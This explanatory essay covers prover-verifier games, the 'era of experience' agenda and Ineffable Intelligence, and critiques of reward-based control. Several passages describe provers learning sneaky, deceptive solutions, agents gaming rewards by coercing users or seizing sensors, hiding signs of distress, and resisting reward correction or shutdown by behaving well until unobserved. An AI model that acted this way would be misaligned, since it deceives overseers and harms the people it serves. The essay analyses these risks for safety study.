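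No person took part in the training. The small verifier stood in for a human, and, somewhat surprisingly, solutions it could check more easily were also easier for people to check. This result depended on the verifier's size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

Sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, although the researchers warn that this test had design flaws. The game therefore produces a model that is good at deceiving people as well as one whose solutions are easy to check. It also requires known answers, so it can't yet be used directly on the tasks where human judgment matters most.

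Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could explain it. Kim and Lee built such a system, with a solver trained only for correctness and a "translator" that rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer, and it gets less reward for a convincing rewrite if that answer is wrong.

On grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, so translation barely reduced accuracy. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same models reached only 22.3%. This loss was much larger than in the original experiment, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of it may come from giving the ordinary prover no room to reason before it wrote its solution. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

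A translation also doesn't have to show how the solver reached its answer, so anyone watching for signs that a model intends to misbehave would still have to read the solver's own reasoning.

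## Ineffable Intelligence and the case for leaving human data behind

Debate and prover-verifier games try to extend human judgment to harder tasks. David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, wants AI to depend much less on people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that future agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from the results of their own actions. Silver has since launched Ineffable Intelligence, a company that plans to use no human data.

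### The argument from AlphaZero

In Silver and Sutton's account, AI gained breadth but lost most of its self-discovery when the field turned to language models. In the 2010s, programs such as AlphaZero discovered strategies that nobody had shown them, but only where somebody could supply a simulator and a precise reward. Language models can handle a wider range of tasks because human writing contains examples of almost every kind. Silver and Sutton predict an "era of experience" that will combine this breadth with self-discovery.

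"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, gives two reasons why more human data won't be enough. AI developers have already used most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will. Existing data also can't contain theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries that nobody has made yet. An agent therefore needs a source of data that gets better as the agent does. Self-play is such a source in Go, and Silver and Sutton think interaction with the world can be one elsewhere.

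Their main example from outside games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton expect these agents to learn continuously over months or years, instead of starting over with each conversation. The agents would act through computers and laboratory instruments as well as text. They might stop reasoning in human language, which is unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought.

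### Rewards from consequences

The essay's most important proposal is to train agents on "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened after an action. People who rate a language model's answers usually judge an action before seeing what it leads to. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" and argue that it caps performance, because the agent can't learn a better strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. An expert who reads a cake recipe and guesses that it will be good is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted is supplying a grounded reward.

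The reward can therefore still depend on people. If users had reported how GPT-4o's flattering advice turned out, a reward based on those reports might have penalized the flattery, but the reports would have arrived later and been harder to collect.

The world offers plenty of signals, such as exam results, heart rate, profit and energy use, but none of them is what a person wants in general. Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user guide a network that selects and combines signals. In a simple version, a fitness assistant's reward could be

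reward = w₁ × heart health + w₂ × sleep + w₃ × steps,

where the weights w depend on what the user has asked for. Learning then happens on two levels. On the lower level, the agent finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current weights. On the upper level, the system adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied with that policy.

Suppose the initial weights overemphasize steps, and the assistant recommends such long walks that the user reports being exhausted. The system then lowers w₃ and raises w₂, and the assistant learns to give different advice. The user makes only a few comments, while the sensors supply thousands of readings. As with the half hour of human driving, a small amount of human data would guide much more learning that doesn't require human data.

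### What Ineffable Intelligence plans

Ineffable Intelligence is based in London. Silver's friend George Rose, an entrepreneur, set it up in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026 after leaving DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep*). In April it raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed round ever, at a valuation of about $5 billion. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*).

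The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes Ineffable Intelligence's aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Its investors call this a "superlearner". Sequoia's *Ineffable Intelligence* describes a system that would start with elementary motor skills and work up to profound intellectual breakthroughs. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it will have no pretraining. In *The Superlearner*, Index Ventures expects it to rediscover language, science and mathematics before going beyond them. Although investors have a reason to make a company sound ambitious, these descriptions are consistent with each other and with Silver's public statements.

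The evidence in the essay supports a more modest plan than abandoning human data. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and DeepSeek's reasoning models, which Silver and Sutton also cite, began with trillions of tokens of text. These examples suggest that an AI trained first on human data can gain a lot from experience, but they don't show that it would do better without that data.

Silver has another reason for leaving out human data. At a 2025 talk in Heidelberg reported by Physics World, he said that giving a machine what people already know doesn't answer AI's deepest question, "which is how it can learn for itself to solve problems". That is a good scientific reason to build a superlearner even if a language model would make the same discoveries sooner.

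FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, a forecaster's analysis from the summer of 2026, found no paper, demonstration or benchmark score from the company, and there still seem to be none in December. FutureSearch's median forecast for a first public result is February 2028, and it considers games or simulated environments the most likely subject, at 33%. Ineffable Intelligence will train its agents in simulations, but Silver has said little about what those simulations contain.

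### Do models inherit human errors?

In Silver's example, a model trained on the writing of a world that believes the Earth is flat would probably describe it as flat too. In the essay's longer version, an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago explains physical events by spirits. With thought from 1,000 years ago it explains them by God, and with thought from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these explanations by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds.

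This argument supports letting AI run experiments, but it is a weak reason to withhold human writing. The people who corrected each error had grown up with it. Einstein learned Newton's mechanics before replacing it, and knowing exactly what it predicted helped physicists see where it failed. Human writing also records observations that conflict with the beliefs of the time, such as the round shadow the Earth casts on the Moon during an eclipse. A learner with both the books and a telescope could find the mistake faster than one with only the telescope.

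A self-taught agent also makes errors of its own. KataGo kept misjudging ring-shaped groups through self-play because the copies it played against all made the same mistake. Experience corrects an error only if the error sometimes leads to a worse result for the agent.

### Does human data set a ceiling?

The essay makes this claim most strongly about models whose rewards come from human judgment, which it says "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Ineffable Intelligence's plan suggests a broader claim, that even starting from human text holds a system back. The mathematics of 2026 is the best available test of that claim, because language models that started from human text proved results that no person had been able to prove.

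In *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, the blogger therandomarchivist lists several results from one week in November. On November 23, Anthropic published a 70-page paper, credited to its model Claude, that proves a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The paper comes with about 73,000 lines of code in the proof language Lean. The conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

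One way to understand the result is to compare two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both combine products that take one number from each row and column. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of an n-by-n table in about n³ steps. Valiant's conjecture implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. If a method uses only additions and multiplications, no fixed power of n would be enough steps for every table size.

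The next day, OpenAI released nine papers, one of which disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture stated that on any flat-sided shape, in any number of dimensions, one can get from any corner to any other along a number of edges that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of sides. In fact, some shapes need far longer routes. The simplex method, a standard way of planning the best use of limited resources, moves along the edges of such shapes, so it can't always be quick from a badly placed starting corner, however it chooses each edge.

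These results show that systems that start from human data can go beyond existing human knowledge, at least in mathematics. Starting from human data may still limit how good they become. AlphaGo Master also started from human games and beat top professionals, yet it lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero. A language model could likewise be far better than any mathematician and still worse than a self-taught system would eventually become, but nobody can compare the two until someone builds the self-taught system.

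Silver and Sutton could also fairly claim part of the credit. A proof checker provides a grounded reward, because it accepts correct proofs whether or not a person appreciates them, and reinforcement learning with such rewards has been a large part of how models learned to reason. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* instead credits GPT-6's work on the Millennium Prize problems to scale alone. Neither explanation is backed by an experiment that separates the effects of scale, human text and reinforcement learning. The narrower claim about human judgment also still stands, since results obtained with a proof checker don't show how far a model would get on tasks where people have to decide what counts as good.

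Starting from human data also lets people tell these systems what to work on. The same blogger describes a 16-year-old who has been working through open conjectures with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. By November 26, her public catalogue had 168 entries, and Lean had fully verified the stated results of 87. A superlearner that had invented its own mathematics might be just as capable, but she would first need a way to communicate her questions to it.

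### Can the method extend beyond games?

Most tasks outside games lack what AlphaGo Zero had in Go, a perfect simulator and a clear winner. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier self-taught agents never got from closed problems such as Go to open-ended ones. They think this is about to change because agents can now use computers much as people do and the world is full of signals that could serve as rewards.

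Learning in the real world is slow, though. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training. If each game had been a one-day laboratory experiment, running them one at a time would have taken over 13,000 years, and running them across 10,000 laboratories would have taken 16 months. Future agents may learn more from each attempt, but AlphaGo Zero depended heavily on fast practice.

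Training in simulation avoids the wait but weakens the argument about inherited error. People write the simulator, or the software that learns to simulate, and their mistakes become part of the agent's world. If the simulated Earth is flat, no experiment inside the simulation will reveal that the real one is round. An agent could still discover consequences of the rules that its designers never noticed, as AlphaZero did in chess. That would be enough for much of mathematics and some engineering, but not for finding new laws of physics.

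EQT Ventures, another investor, cites evolution as a precedent because it produced minds that can do mathematics with no earlier intelligence to imitate. Evolution does show that intelligence can arise without a teacher, but it took billions of years, had the whole physical world as its environment, and did not have to produce anything that anyone had asked for.

A superlearner that starts with random behavior might also never earn its first reward, which is why AlphaStar relied on human games. Kahn reports that six senior researchers and managers joined Silver as "cofounders", and three of them worked on AlphaStar. Training the agent in gradually harder simulations, as was done with the Generals.io agent, might solve the problem without human examples. People would then be choosing what the agent learns and in what order, so the system would still depend on a lot of human knowledge even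 though it used no human data.

Some of this work may become automatic. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* describes a method from Induction Labs in which a model chooses its own actions as it explores a computer's command line. The model reached up to five times as many different states as one following a fixed policy. The company then used only this self-generated experience to train a second model to predict what the command line would do, and reports that this model beat GPT-5.6 Sol at the task. This is encouraging evidence for learning from experience, but a command line always gives an exact response to each command. Li, a cofounder, says that the industry still relies too heavily on people to build the environments where agents learn.

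### Who chooses the reward

The choice of reward matters more as an agent becomes more capable, because a capable agent is better at finding unintended ways to earn reward. This is the main point of a reply to Silver and Sutton by Steven Byrnes, who works full time on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents. He agrees that such agents are coming and will be very powerful, but he thinks Silver and Sutton's plan for controlling the agents' goals would fail.

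A weak fitness assistant can improve the user's heart rate and step count only by giving good advice. A very powerful one could also force the user to exercise, or take control of the device that reports the readings. Changing the weights on heart health, sleep and steps doesn't remove this problem, because an agent could score well on any mixture of them by coercing the user. Byrnes objects that the two-level scheme searches for the best reward within a set where every option is dangerous.

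Designers could reward only short-term results, so that the agent gains nothing from elaborate schemes. But the ability to pursue goals over months or years is one of the main benefits that Silver and Sutton promise.

Even a well-chosen reward might not produce the intended goals. The reward shapes an agent's values, but the agent plans using the values it has learned so far. Byrnes compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug, even though it would feel very rewarding, because they don't want to become people who want it. An agent might likewise resist a correction to its reward because the correction would change what it wants.

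### Would a superlearner care about people?

Language models first learn to predict what people write, so they start from human ways of behaving. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", but he doesn't expect this to continue without more work. A superlearner with no pretraining would not start from human ways of behaving.

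An agent trained without human data might still develop many human concepts. AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts by itself, presumably because they are useful to any chess player. An agent that moves through a physical world would probably develop ideas of objects, distance and cause for similar reasons. Concepts such as a promise or an insult depend on people, so an agent could hardly learn them from a simulation without people.

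Understanding people is also different from caring about them. In Byrnes's example, someone sees a man named Ahmed in line and learns that the line leads to ice cream. This tells them how to get ice cream but gives them no reason to want Ahmed to have any, or to respect his place in line. Most people do respect it, because their social instincts make fitting in and being liked feel good in themselves. Byrnes thinks that a reinforcement learning agent would need something similar in its reward, and that nobody yet knows how to write it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that without a conceptual breakthrough, the future AI he expects will not be even "slightly nice".

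That prediction is much stronger than the evidence for it. No agent of this kind exists, and we can't infer much from today's small self-taught agents about one that understands people well. Agents in Overcooked learned to accommodate their partners without any human data, but they did so because it earned them reward. Byrnes worries about what an agent would do once it could earn more reward by not cooperating.

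### The proponents' answers

Silver and Sutton accept that their approach raises some risks. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. Silver has also endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Silver and Sutton's main answer to a bad reward is to correct it over time. If people became worried about how many resources an agent told to make paperclips was using, the system could change the reward long before the resources ran out. People also revise the targets they set for each other after somebody games the system. Silver and Sutton add that, as with people, this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

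They also hope that an agent could notice when it was causing distress and change its behavior. This would help if the reward properly accounted for distress, but if it depended only on visible signs of distress, the agent could get as much reward by hiding the signs as by removing the cause.

Byrnes agrees that correcting the reward works now and expects it to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail when an agent can plan well enough to foresee and prevent the correction, for example by behaving well until nobody can switch it off. Experiments can't easily settle the disagreement because both sides expect early systems to be correctable. Better evidence for Silver and Sutton would be an agent that allowed a correction it clearly understood was coming and could have prevented, but nobody has tested their two-level scheme on an agent that capable.

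The essay's last safety argument is that the real world is slow. Even a drug designed by AI needs trials that take time, so agents that learn from physical experience can't improve themselves overnight. Training in simulation removes much of this protection, because a simulated world can run as fast as the computers allow.

In return, simulation would let developers study agents before giving them access to anything real. They could put an agent in charge of something that simulated people need, change its reward halfway through, and see whether it interferes. They could repeat the test thousands of times and stop it whenever they liked. The tests would be most informative for agents that can't tell they are in a simulation. A superlearner that has spent its whole life in one might not suspect it at first, but it would have to learn about the outside world before it could be much use there.
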